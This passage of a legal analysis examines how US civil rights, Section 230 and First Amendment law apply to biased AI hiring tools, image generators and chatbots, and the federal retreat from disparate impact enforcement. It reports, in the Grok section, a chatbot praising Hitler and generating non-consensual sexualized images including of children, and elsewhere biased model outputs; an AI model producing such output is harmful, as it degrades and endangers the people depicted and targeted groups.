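The classifier is a weak point. When Mucher and colleagues checked 300 images by hand, the two human raters agreed with each other more than with Gemini. Agreement was poorest for Hispanic people. The prompts also deliberately covered occupations, surnames and places where each racial group is well represented, so the averages do not describe ordinary use. But the shortage of Black people in Imagen's output is too large for these problems to explain easily.

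Matching the census also does not make a model fair. About 5% of American lawyers are Black, and a generator that reproduces this figure also reproduces the effects of past exclusion. Mucher and colleagues leave the choice of standard to schools and other buyers.

A child who repeatedly sees generated images of white lawyers may be harmed, but she has not been refused anything that federal civil rights law governs. The images matter more legally when someone uses them in an ad. In *Ragin v. New York Times* (1991), the Second Circuit held that housing ads showing only white models could indicate an unlawful racial preference. If a landlord generated 20 pictures of tenants and the model drew Black people at Imagen's overall rate, there would be a 79% chance that none showed a Black person. The landlord could be liable even though the software produced the pattern, because he would choose the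 pictures and publish the ad.

### Does generative AI leave no practice to challenge?

In *Epistemic Subordination* (August 2026), Abiri and Towfigh argue that the law has a more basic problem than the settings it does not cover. Disparate impact law, they write, compares a practice with a neutral baseline and needs an identifiable practice to strike down, such as a diploma requirement. They argue that a generative model has neither. Its training data come from an internet dominated by majority cultures, and its output depends on billions of parameters that nobody can examine individually. One company may train the model, another adjust it and a third use it.

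Abiri and Towfigh conclude that the law should regulate the training of AI models. They argue that adjustments made after training change a model's output but not its underlying assumptions. They cite Google's Gemini, which generated images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers when Google tried to make its images more diverse.

But disparate impact law has never required a neutral baseline in this sense. In *Griggs*, the Court compared the shares of Black and white people who met the company's requirements, without having to imagine a culturally neutral aptitude test. An employer's use of a language model to screen applicants can likewise count as an employment practice, and an expert can compare selection rates without interpreting the model's parameters. If nobody can isolate the cause of a disparity, Title VII's exception for inseparable processes may help the plaintiff.

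The claim that the law has nothing to change in such a model is also too strong. In the study by Mucher and colleagues, image generators gave very different results for the same prompts, so a competitor's model could serve as a less discriminatory alternative. Abiri and Towfigh themselves describe ways to change training, including building smaller models for particular communities.

Their argument is much stronger where nobody makes a decision about a person. When a model gives millions of people answers that treat one culture as normal, there are no selection rates to compare. Antidiscrimination law fails in such cases because it doesn't cover the setting, and it would fail even if the model were simple enough to inspect.

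### Does Section 230 protect generated output?

Even when someone has a claim, Section 230 may block it. Under the statute, an online service is not treated as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider." A content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. AOL won *Noah* partly on this ground, because other users had written the insults. A chatbot generates its own answers, so its developer has a weaker argument for immunity.

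The court in *Liapes* also rejected a Section 230 defense. It relied on *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), in which a website lost its protection because it required users to state preferences such as the sex of a roommate. Facebook likewise collected users' ages and genders and used them to decide who saw ads. Facebook had not written the insurers' ads, so the claim depended on its role in choosing the audience.

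Judge Seeborg considered generated text directly in *Bouck*. Advertisers had allegedly used Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool to produce scam ads. When a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an ad about 10% weekly returns, it added lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Seeborg ruled in March 2026 that Section 230 does not protect Meta from liability for false statements that its AI wrote. The same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms*, he held that Section 230 does protect Meta when its algorithms only spread ads that scammers wrote.

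Seeborg still dismissed *Bouck* in June because the case had become a claim that Meta's own false statements led people to buy shares, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. A federal securities statute barred the plaintiffs from bringing that claim under state law.

Chris Cox, who helped write Section 230 as a congressman, agrees that companies are not immune from liability for what their chatbots create, according to *Reason*. The American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* describes the counterargument that the output depends heavily on the user's prompt and that courts have often protected neutral tools. This argument is plausible when a user dictates an insult and the model repeats it, but not when a user asks for a recipe and the model produces a slur.

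Some developers themselves seem to doubt that Section 230 protects them. Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play fictional characters, had not raised Section 230 in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, according to an interview in Fortune (2025). Congress could settle the question by adopting Senator Josh Hawley's 2023 proposal to exclude generative AI from the statute.

Companies are also less able to delay cases with this defense. In August 2026, Judge Jacqueline Nguyen held for the Ninth Circuit in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* that a company cannot immediately appeal a ruling that denies it Section 230 protection. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) notes that the court did not decide the merits. In the western states, plaintiffs who defeat the defense early can therefore usually proceed to discovery.

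### Does the First Amendment protect it?

The First Amendment protects most offensive speech from government punishment. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Supreme Court held that the government could not refuse to register a trademark because it demeaned a racial group. If chatbot answers count as speech, a law that fined developers for racist answers would probably be unconstitutional.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had been talking to a Character.AI chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of them in May 2025 (Akin Gump, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, 2025). According to the Free Speech Center, she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech. But she let the company assert its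 users' right to receive that output.

FIRE, a free speech organization, argued that Conway had broken with a tradition of applying the First Amendment to new technologies. It has a good point about users, who can have an interest in reading something whether or not a person wrote it. Midwestern Citizen's *When Chatbots Talk* reports that the parties have since settled, so no appeals court will review her ruling.

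Protection for generated speech would not extend to every output. Defamation law, for example, covers false statements of fact about identifiable people. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google, alleging that its chatbot Bard spread false sexual assault accusations about him and linked him to a white supremacist. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the case continue, relying at this stage on ordinary defamation precedents, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Defamation law would rarely cover a slur against a whole racial group, because such a slur identifies nobody in particular and usually states no fact that a court could find false.

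Developers may struggle to use Section 230, which requires them to argue that someone else created the output, while also claiming First Amendment protection for that output as their own expression. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) warns that they could lose both protections. It discusses an August 2026 ruling by a California judge that social media feeds based on users' own interests are not the platforms' speech. That ruling is on appeal and did not concern generated text.

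The First Amendment also limits possible remedies for stereotyped images. Mucher and colleagues caution that forcing a private developer to meet demographic targets could be compelled speech. They think requiring the developer to measure and disclose the model's results would be easier to defend.

### Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has produced racist answers and sexual deepfakes. In July 2025 it praised Hitler in posts on Musk's platform X. Around the end of that year, users began asking it to undress people in photographs. A study estimated that Grok made about 3 million photorealistic sexualized images, including roughly 23,000 of children, in the first 11 days after X introduced a one-click image editor.

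In August 2025, months before the flood of images, fifteen organizations used the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent Request for Investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* to ask state and federal officials to investigate a "spicy" setting in Grok's image and video generator. California's attorney general opened an investigation after the flood, in January 2026, and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later.

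Victims have mostly sued without relying on civil rights statutes. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI for harassment on January 15, alleging that Grok had altered photos of her, including some from her childhood (Bloomberg Law, *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images*, 2026). A week later, a South Carolina woman filed a proposed class action in California. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that she had posted a picture of herself fully clothed and found the next day that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. The suit alleges that xAI knew of the danger to women and girls and failed to build in safeguards (Bloomberg Law, *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, 2026).

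Sex is an obvious protected characteristic in this case, but xAI is neither these women's employer nor their school. They could try suing under the Unruh Act, arguing that a service that undresses women in images does not treat them equally. They would have to prove that xAI intended to discriminate, and they would also have to overcome *Bouck*'s distinction between targeting and exclusion. A claim that the product was dangerous would not require them to do either.

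So far the class action has won only procedural rulings. In July a judge let the women keep their names secret, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable (Kim, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*, 2026). In September the court refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Another woman's suit is going to Texas, since a New York judge declined in July to halt its transfer (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images*, 2026).

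Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in March, alleging that Grok had turned their photos into child sexual abuse material. Miller (2026) expects the case to test Section 230 in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*. xAI could argue that users requested the images, and in July it sued one of its own users over abusive images, as Techdirt reported in *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). But under the reasoning in *Bouck*, xAI would remain responsible for whatever Grok added.

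Minnesota regulates the tool itself. Since August 1, 2026, the state has been able to fine companies up to $500,000 per violation for letting users create nude images of real people without consent. xAI, which has also challenged Colorado's AI discrimination law, sued on First Amendment grounds. It argued that 100,000 images could cost a company $50 billion and that the ban might cover satire, such as a picture of two politicians as sumo wrestlers, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). The Justice Department backed xAI, and some free speech groups also thought parts of the law were too broad, as Klasfeld (2026) reports in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*.

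Judge Donovan Frank refused on September 4 to suspend the law. He found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and had waited too long to sue, but he called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). xAI's objection about satire deserves an answer, though a court could protect satire by reading the law narrowly. The company had told the court that it would suspend features for Minnesota users to avoid fines, which would be a faster change than any of the victims' lawsuits has achieved so far.

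Public Citizen and other advocacy groups tried to influence which AI systems the government buys. In August 2025 they asked the White House budget office to keep Grok out of federal agencies, citing its racist and antisemitic answers. The next month, the government's purchasing agency agreed to offer Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents per agency, and in January 2026 the Defense Department announced that it would put Grok on its networks.

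## Federal agency enforcement and its withdrawal

Federal agencies enforce most civil rights statutes. An agency can demand a company's records before anyone sues, which would solve the main problem facing the woman the insurance company rejected. Since 2025, however, the agencies have largely given up disparate impact cases, where plaintiffs need those records most.

### From charge to lawsuit

An EEOC case usually begins with a charge from a worker or applicant. The agency notifies the employer within 10 days and invites a written response, according to the EEOC's *What You Can Expect After a Charge is Filed*. Investigators can then interview witnesses, visit the workplace and issue subpoenas, which they can ask a court to enforce. If they find reasonable cause to believe the employer discriminated, the agency must try conciliation, a voluntary negotiation over a remedy. If that fails,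 the agency can sue or give the worker or applicant a notice that lets them sue.

The EEOC can investigate without a complaint from a victim. According to the agency, one of its commissioners can sign a charge on her own initiative or after a tip from an organization, and in age cases investigators can start without any charge. This is useful when software scores people, because those who do not know that a model scored them rarely complain.

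In *EEOC v. Kronos* (2010), the EEOC subpoenaed the developer of a hiring test for evidence about it, although the charge was against the employer that used the test. Vicky Sandy, who had hearing and speech impairments, filed the charge after she applied to a Kroger supermarket in West Virginia and got a low score on Kronos's personality test. The trial judge limited the subpoena to a few jobs at Kroger's West Virginia stores. A federal appeals court removed those limits but did not let the agency ask about race, because Sandy's charge concerned disability. Derek Mobley's lawyers, by contrast, could not demand evidence until their case had survived a motion to dismiss.

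The EEOC can also seek relief for a group without asking a judge to certify a class, as the Supreme Court held in *General Telephone v. EEOC* (1980). But its subpoenas do not override attorney-client privilege, so bias tests like Workday's could stay secret from the government too.

Large cases have become harder for the EEOC's lawyers to start. In early 2026 the agency's commissioners voted 2–1 along party lines to require their approval for most lawsuits, according to Law360's *What To Watch As EEOC Consolidates Litigation Authority* (2026). The requirement covers claims of systemic bias and cases with at least 15 affected workers, which would include almost any serious case about hiring software.

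### iTutorGroup

The EEOC's first settlement over AI hiring software was with iTutorGroup, a company that hired Americans to teach English online to students in China. iTutorGroup had allegedly built age limits into its application software, 55 for women and 60 for men.

*EEOC Settles Its First Discrimination Lawsuit Involving Artificial Intelligence Hiring Software* (Karasik, Maatman and Schaller, 2023) describes a job that required only a bachelor's degree and an application that required a date of birth. Wendy Pincus, who was over 55, was rejected immediately and filed a charge. The EEOC tried conciliation and then sued in May 2022.

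iTutorGroup denied the allegations but agreed to pay $365,000 (EEOC, 2023). It had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants, so the average payment was less than $1,825. The court issued the consent decree in September 2023, after the company had stopped hiring in the United States. If it resumes, the decree forbids it to ask for applicants' birth dates before making a job offer and requires it to contact and interview the applicants it rejected. The EEOC can inspect the company's records and question its staff for at least five years.

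The alleged rule used age and sex explicitly, so this was a disparate treatment case, although Karasik and colleagues present the settlement as a warning about software with a disparate impact. The EEOC could bring the same case today if the commissioners approved. But if a model had learned from past hiring decisions to give older applicants low scores, the agency would close the charge without evidence that someone intended this.

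### Rite Aid

In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used consumer protection law against Rite Aid, a drugstore chain. The FTC alleged that from 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting or other trouble. The system compared customers with tens of thousands of images, many of poor quality, and produced thousands of false matches. Employees followed and searched innocent customers, called the police on them, or accused them in front of their families. False matches were more likely in stores in plurality-Black and plurality-Asian neighborhoods than in plurality-white ones. Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it.

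Civil rights statutes would have done little for those customers. Title II covers places such as restaurants and theaters but generally not drugstores, and Section 1981 requires proof of intentional discrimination. The FTC relied instead on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Perkins Coie's *FTC Signals Tough Line in First AI Discrimination Case Under Section 5* describes the case as the agency's first action to treat discriminatory use of AI as an unfair practice.

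Rite Aid settled and agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years and to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. If it later used a similar system, it would have to assess the risks every year, including any disproportionate effect by race, sex, age or disability, according to Morrison Foerster's *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus*. Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025, so the order now has little practical effect.

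Only part of the case would survive today. In August 2026 the FTC decided to stop bringing all discrimination claims under Section 5, so it would probably drop the allegation about race. But the rest of the complaint, that a store accused customers based on software it had never tested, does not depend on race. A settlement on that basis would still help Black and Asian customers, though it might not lead to equal treatment. If a company halved its false matches in every store, customers in Black and Asian neighborhoods would still be just as disadvantaged relative to other customers.

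### The withdrawal, step by step

In January 2025, soon after President Trump took office, the EEOC removed its AI guidance from its website, including its 2023 advice on measuring the disparate impact of hiring software. Employers lost a useful explanation, but the guidance had never been law.

On April 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible." The order cannot repeal a statute, but it told agencies to give enforcement of this liability low priority. Banks and colleagues note that it also told agencies to reconsider pending cases and consent decrees that rely on disparate impact, and to explore whether federal law could override state protections.

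The EEOC decided that September to close charges based only on disparate impact. An applicant whose charge is closed can still sue, but she loses the chance to have investigators collect the data for her first. National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the agency made intentional discrimination its formal priority in an enforcement plan of June 4, 2026. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democratic appointee, objected that AI hiring tools can contain "inherent biases," according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

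In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed the disparate impact provisions of its Title VI regulations. The repeal had a greater effect than the EEOC's policy because, after *Alexander v. Sandoval*, only agencies could enforce such rules. If a police department that receives Justice Department grants uses software that sends patrols disproportionately to Black neighborhoods, neither the residents nor the Justice Department now has a Title VI claim without evidence of intent.

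The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published its rule deleting the "effects test" for credit in April 2026. Greenberg Traurig notes that the rule also restricts special purpose credit programs, through which lenders can help disadvantaged groups. The change could matter even if courts later find the rule invalid because the Bureau misread the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), since the Act protects lenders who follow an official Bureau rule in good faith. A lender sued over a biased model will probably rely on that protection, though a plaintiff could reply that the rule did not require the lender to use the model.

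HUD gave a different reason for its January 2026 proposal to delete its housing rule. According to Baker Donelson's *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind*, HUD wants to leave the question of disparate impact liability to judges because *Loper Bright* freed them from deferring to agencies. The law firm finds this puzzling because courts may still consider an agency's expertise.

In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued two opinions on disparate impact. On June 9, in response to a request from EEOC Chair Andrea Lucas, the office declared the agency's guidelines under Title VII unconstitutional. That opinion would keep disparate impact only as a tool to "smoke out" likely intentional discrimination. On June 12 the office advised the FTC in *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability*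 (2026) that ECOA does not allow disparate impact claims at all.

On June 30 the EEOC rescinded two documents, both nearly 40 years old, that had explained when employers could adopt voluntary affirmative action plans. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) notes that this did not overturn the Supreme Court decisions that allow some of those plans. It also did not rescind the 1978 guidelines on selection procedures, which the EEOC is separately seeking to rescind.

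The FTC followed on August 7 with its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, which ended disparate impact claims under ECOA and discrimination claims under Section 5. The agency also agreed to modify settlement obligations for two car dealerships and a person formerly associated with a third, but not for Rite Aid.

| Law | Federal position | Who can still bring a disparate impact claim |
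| --- | --- | --- |
| Title VII | The EEOC closes charges based only on impact | Workers and applicants, after filing a charge |
| Title VI | The Justice Department has repealed its own impact rules | Nobody under those rules; other funding agencies, under any rules they keep |
| Fair Housing Act | HUD has proposed deleting its rule | Injured renters and buyers, and some organizations |
| ECOA | The CFPB and FTC recognize only intentional discrimination | Borrowers, if a court accepts that the statute allows it |
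| Section 5 of the FTC Act | The FTC brings no discrimination claims | Nobody, because consumers cannot sue under Section 5 |

### Can anyone challenge the withdrawal in court?

People harmed by a federal rule can ask a judge to set it aside, as fair housing groups did with HUD's new grant rules. Making an agency enforce a law is much harder. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce, although it left open an exception for an agency that abandons its legal duties altogether.

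Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver, sued the EEOC in October 2025 for abandoning disparate impact charges. She had complained to the agency that delivery quotas left drivers no time for toilet breaks, which she said harmed women more than men. Workers in her position have a better argument than most, because Title VII says the EEOC "shall" investigate a charge. But the agency does not have to sue, and it could perhaps satisfy the statute with a very short investigation.

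### What the opinions bind

Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) explains that the Title VII opinion guides the EEOC but does not amend the statute or bind courts. *Griggs* and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 remain in force, so Judge Lin can still apply them in *Mobley v. Workday*.

An employer that stops validating its software because of the opinion is therefore taking a risk. Title VII protects employers who rely in good faith on a written interpretation by the EEOC, but this opinion came from the Office of Legal Counsel. If the EEOC adopted the opinion's reading in a formal interpretation, employers might gain a defense against private suits that they now lack, which could harm plaintiffs more than the opinion itself.

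Some companies are already testing less. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) cites labor economists who say that fewer new clients have asked for broad audits in recent years. The EEOC has also proposed to end its requirement that employers report the race and sex of their workforces. Those reports were among the few records that Mobley's lawyers got from Workday.

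### The reasons and the replies

The administration's main argument is that disparate impact law causes the discrimination it is meant to prevent. An employer that fears a lawsuit over unequal results may start hiring by race to equalize them, which the administration believes violates equal protection. The FTC adds that almost any policy affects groups differently, so enforcers can choose which disparities to pursue based on their politics. It cites law professor Gail Heriot's unclaimed offer to give $10,000 to charity if anyone could name a real job qualification with no disparate impact on any group.

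Heriot may well be right about disparities, but employers can justify them, and many do. The concern about hiring by race is more serious, though employers can often reduce the risk by checking whether their tests predict good work.

The FTC also attacks the evidence. It calls inferring race from names and addresses "dodgy," which is a reasonable worry, since wrong inferences can distort the measured disparity. But it also lists Fisher's exact test among other "suspect" methods, which is hard to understand, because the test works the same way in a drug trial.

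Former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a reply to the Title VII opinion on July 1. As Husch Blackwell summarizes it, they argue that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination, because since 1964 it has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities. They object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined. They also call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check automated systems for unjustified barriers.

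The former officials have the better reading of Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion presumes that selection procedures are job related, but the 1991 Act makes the employer prove that they are. The Office acknowledges that Congress passed this part of the Act to override *Wards Cove*, which had left the burden of persuasion on workers. *Griggs* is also a problem for the opinion, because the lower courts in that case had found no discriminatory intent. The Office answers that there was at least a serious risk of such intent at Duke Power. That is true, but the Supreme Court did not base its decision on that risk.

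The opinion on credit is stronger because ECOA forbids creditors to "discriminate" on the basis of race and other characteristics but lacks the language about results that the Court relied on in *Inclusive Communities*. In 2018 the same office advised that a disparate impact reading of ECOA was reasonable, but it did not decide whether that reading was the best one.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, said in 2024 that every court that had considered the question had accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA, according to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. The FTC now replies that no appeals court has held that ECOA allows these claims, and that no court has applied the test from *Inclusive Communities* to ECOA. If the FTC is right, borrowers can cite many favorable decisions, but those decisions contain little reasoning that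 answers its current objection.

National Law Review reports that some states have responded to the federal withdrawal by reinforcing or expressly recognizing disparate impact liability in their own law. In December 2025, the month of the Title VI repeal, New Jersey's attorney general announced new disparate impact rules that cover automated hiring tools.

### What agencies still pursue

Federal agencies still enforce the ban on intentional discrimination, which can include using proxies for protected characteristics. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that a lender discriminates intentionally if it picks a neutral characteristic because it believes the characteristic correlates with a protected one. Its example is an employer that targets workers by pension status on the assumption that they are older. But the government can no longer bring a case if a model finds such a proxy by itself.

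Statistics can also still be some evidence of motive. By the office's reasoning, an employer raises suspicion if it refuses an alternative that works equally well and has a smaller racial disparity. Suppose the insurance company kept its model after learning that another version was just as accurate, cost the same and rejected far fewer Black applicants. An agency that chose to investigate could treat that refusal as a sign of intent.

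The same insurer might also attract an investigation by switching models. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even race-neutral steps are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to change the racial balance. On that view, choosing one of two equally accurate models because it selects more Black applicants could be unlawful. The insurer would be safer if it switched for another documented reason, such as better prediction of job performance.

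Lucas has encouraged white men to bring claims over diversity programs they consider discriminatory, as Bloomberg Government reports, and one consulting firm has seen more interest from employers in how their practices affect white men. Such claims could apply to AI systems if a developer had deliberately adjusted scores in favor of women or minorities. But several studies found language models that favored Black or female candidates without being instructed to. If the agencies apply their policy consistently, they will give a white man rejected by such a model no more help than they give a Black woman whom another model scores lower.

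The FTC may also put pressure on developers through a policy statement on the accuracy of AI systems, which it proposed in 2026. Free Press, an advocacy group that opposes the proposal, contends in *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* that it would discourage AI companies from correcting algorithmic bias. In *Comments of Free Press*, filed in July, Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026) argue that the FTC has no authority to dictate what AI systems produce. The FTC similarly argues that its previous leaders stretched Section 5, the statute it relies on for the proposal, to cover discrimination.

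## Constitutional challenges to rules against unequal AI outcomes

A future attorney general could quickly withdraw the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions. If the Supreme Court adopted the constitutional argument behind them, that argument would last much longer, because Congress cannot overrule a constitutional decision by passing a statute. Banks and colleagues therefore see the Court's reading of the Constitution as a threat to antidiscrimination law that will outlast the Trump administration.

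The argument rests on equal protection, a guarantee in the Fourteenth Amendment that courts also apply to the federal government. It has three premises:

1. Liability for disparate impact makes companies pay attention to race, because they have to compare racial groups to find out whether they are breaking the law.
2. A company that changes its practices because of that comparison is classifying people by race.
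3. A good motive, such as helping a disadvantaged group, does not excuse a racial classification.

Equal protection limits governments, not private companies, but Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned in 2009 that a government that may not discriminate by race also may not make others do so. Under that reasoning, a law that pushes employers to classify people by race would face strict scrutiny, meaning courts would uphold it only if it were narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

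### Three Supreme Court decisions

Scalia was writing in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, had given its firefighters promotion exams. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black candidates and 20% of Hispanic candidates. No Black candidate scored high enough on the lieutenant or captain exam to be promoted immediately. The city promoted nobody because it feared a disparate impact suit. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued the city for disparate treatment under Title VII.

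The Court ruled five to four for the firefighters. It held that an employer may take a race-based step to avoid disparate impact liability only if it has "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. The gap in pass rates was enough for a prima facie case, but New Haven lacked strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally good alternative.

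Because the firefighters won under Title VII, the Court did not decide whether disparate impact liability violates equal protection. The majority also wrote that an employer may consider how to design a test that is fair to people of all races before giving it. In a solo concurrence, Scalia argued that the disparate impact provisions put a "racial thumb on the scales" and predicted a "war" between disparate impact law and equal protection.

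In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court ended the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Admissions officers there knew each applicant's race and could count it in the applicant's favor. The Court held that goals such as training future leaders were too vague for judges to measure, and that favoring some applicants necessarily hurt others. Equal protection doesn't bind Harvard, a private university, but Title VI does because Harvard takes federal money. Banks and colleagues note that nobody in the case challenged the assumption that Title VI forbids whatever equal protection forbids.

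The decision did not concern Title VII, and it did not settle whether a school may adopt race-neutral criteria to change its racial mix. In 2024, the Court declined to hear a case on that question, involving a selective public high school in Virginia that had dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for the best students from each middle school. The Asian American share of admitted students fell from 73% to 54%. A federal appeals court had upheld the policy. Justice Samuel Alito wanted to hear the case, arguing that a neutral policy can be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter a school's racial composition.

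Justice Alito wrote the majority opinion in *Louisiana v. Callais*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on April 29, 2026. The case concerned Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which Congress amended in 1982 to forbid practices that result in unequal voting rights. A federal judge had held that Louisiana probably violated Section 2 by drawing only one congressional district with a Black majority. Louisiana then drew a second, and a group of non-Black voters sued.

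The Court struck down the new map by six votes to three. It held that complying with Section 2 can justify using race, but that Section 2 had not required the second district. Under the Court's reading, a state is liable only when the evidence supports "a strong inference" that it intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. The Court reasoned that the Fifteenth Amendment, which Section 2 enforces, bars only intentional discrimination, so Congress could not use its power under that amendment to prohibit "mere disparate impact."

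Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that the majority had turned a test of effects into a test of purpose. Five weeks later, the Court applied *Callais* in an unsigned order that mentioned "our colorblind Constitution." Banks and colleagues say a majority had never endorsed that phrase before. They acknowledge that *Callais* leaves the disparate impact rules of Title VII and the Fair Housing Act in place. But they doubt those rules are safe, because Section 2 was perhaps Congress's clearest instruction to consider racial effects.

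One part of the reasoning in *Callais* does not carry over easily to private employers, because Congress does not need the Fourteenth or Fifteenth Amendment to regulate them. It can rely on its power over interstate commerce, as the Supreme Court noted in *Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), and that power lets it forbid unintended harm. State governments are more likely to benefit from *Callais*, because workers can sue them for damages under Title VII only where Congress has validly used its power to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment. In 1999 the Eleventh Circuit upheld Title VII's disparate impact provisions on that basis in a case against Alabama, and *Callais* gives states a new reason to challenge that ruling.

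The federal government has already used *Callais* outside voting cases. In a filing to join a 2024 lawsuit against Evanston, Illinois, the Justice Department cites the decision to argue that the city's reparations program violates equal protection and the Fair Housing Act. That program explicitly selects people by race, so the case will not show whether *Callais* also threatens liability for neutral practices.

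### Choosing the fairer of two models

Suppose the insurance company has not yet used either of the two equally accurate models from the earlier example. Neither takes race as an input. From 500 past applicants of each race, the first model selects 200 Black and 300 white applicants, and the second selects 250 of each. The insurer chooses the second because its racial gap is smaller.

The first premise is partly true here, because the insurer compared the groups at least partly because the law could make it liable for a disparity. But disparate impact law doesn't always require attention to race. Duke Power could have complied by checking whether a high school diploma predicted good work and dropping the requirement when it did not. The premise fits better at the third step of a disparate impact case, where an employer can lose for refusing a less discriminatory alternative. To avoid losing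 this way, the employer has to compare practices by their effects on racial groups.

The second premise is much weaker. The second model gives the same score to any two people who submit the same résumé, whatever their race. The insurer looked only at group totals, and in *Inclusive Communities* the Supreme Court said that "mere awareness of race" does not by itself invalidate a housing authority's efforts to reduce segregation.

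The Justice Department would answer that the insurer's purpose matters, as well as whether its model uses race. If the insurer had chosen the first model to hire fewer Black people, everyone would call that intentional discrimination, even though the model ignores race. Choosing the second to hire more Black people, and therefore fewer white people, looks like the same act in reverse. Under the third premise, the insurer then could not defend its choice by saying it meant well.

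This argument is serious, but the two choices are not really symmetrical. All 50 capable people whom the first model rejected were Black, and all 50 unsuitable people it selected were white. The second model makes as many mistakes but divides them evenly. An insurer that wants to avoid one-sided mistakes would also reject a model whose mistakes disadvantaged white applicants in the same way. Its legal position would be weaker if it kept changing models until its workforce matched a racial target.

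The third premise is well established for governments. Banks and colleagues trace it through decisions from 1978 onward in which the Court refused to treat helpful racial classifications more leniently than harmful ones. The premise is less secure for private employers, because *Weber* and a 1987 decision allow some voluntary affirmative action under Title VII.

Banks and colleagues cite two articles that disagree about where the second premise applies. In *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang predict that courts will probably treat most methods of making algorithms fairer as affirmative action. They think cases about government contracts may offer a defense, because those cases allow race-based remedies for an institution's own past discrimination. An employer with Duke Power's history of discrimination could use that defense, unlike a new company.

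Pauline Kim replies in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that a developer can consider race when reducing a model's bias without classifying anyone by race. Developers make many choices in building a model, and no applicant has a right to the version that would have favored him. Kim's view fits the insurer's choice better because the insurer had no existing practice to abandon. Ho and Xiang's warning applies more strongly when a method uses an applicant's own race to help determine the result.

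The insurer's choice would be harder to defend if it had already used the first model. Suppose it had told 300 white applicants that they had advanced, then noticed the disparity and canceled the results. Those applicants would be much like the New Haven firefighters, who had spent months preparing for an exam under announced rules. Richard Primus, a law professor who concluded in 2003 that equal protection does not forbid disparate impact statutes, suggested in 2010 that *Ricci* could be read as a case about visible victims like these. On that reading, the insurer could still change models for future applicants.

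Using different thresholds for different races is the clearest violation. If the insurer advanced white applicants who scored at least 70 and Black applicants who scored at least 65, a Black applicant with a score of 67 would advance, but a white applicant with the same score would not. That is a racial classification by any definition, and Title VII already forbids it for job-related tests.

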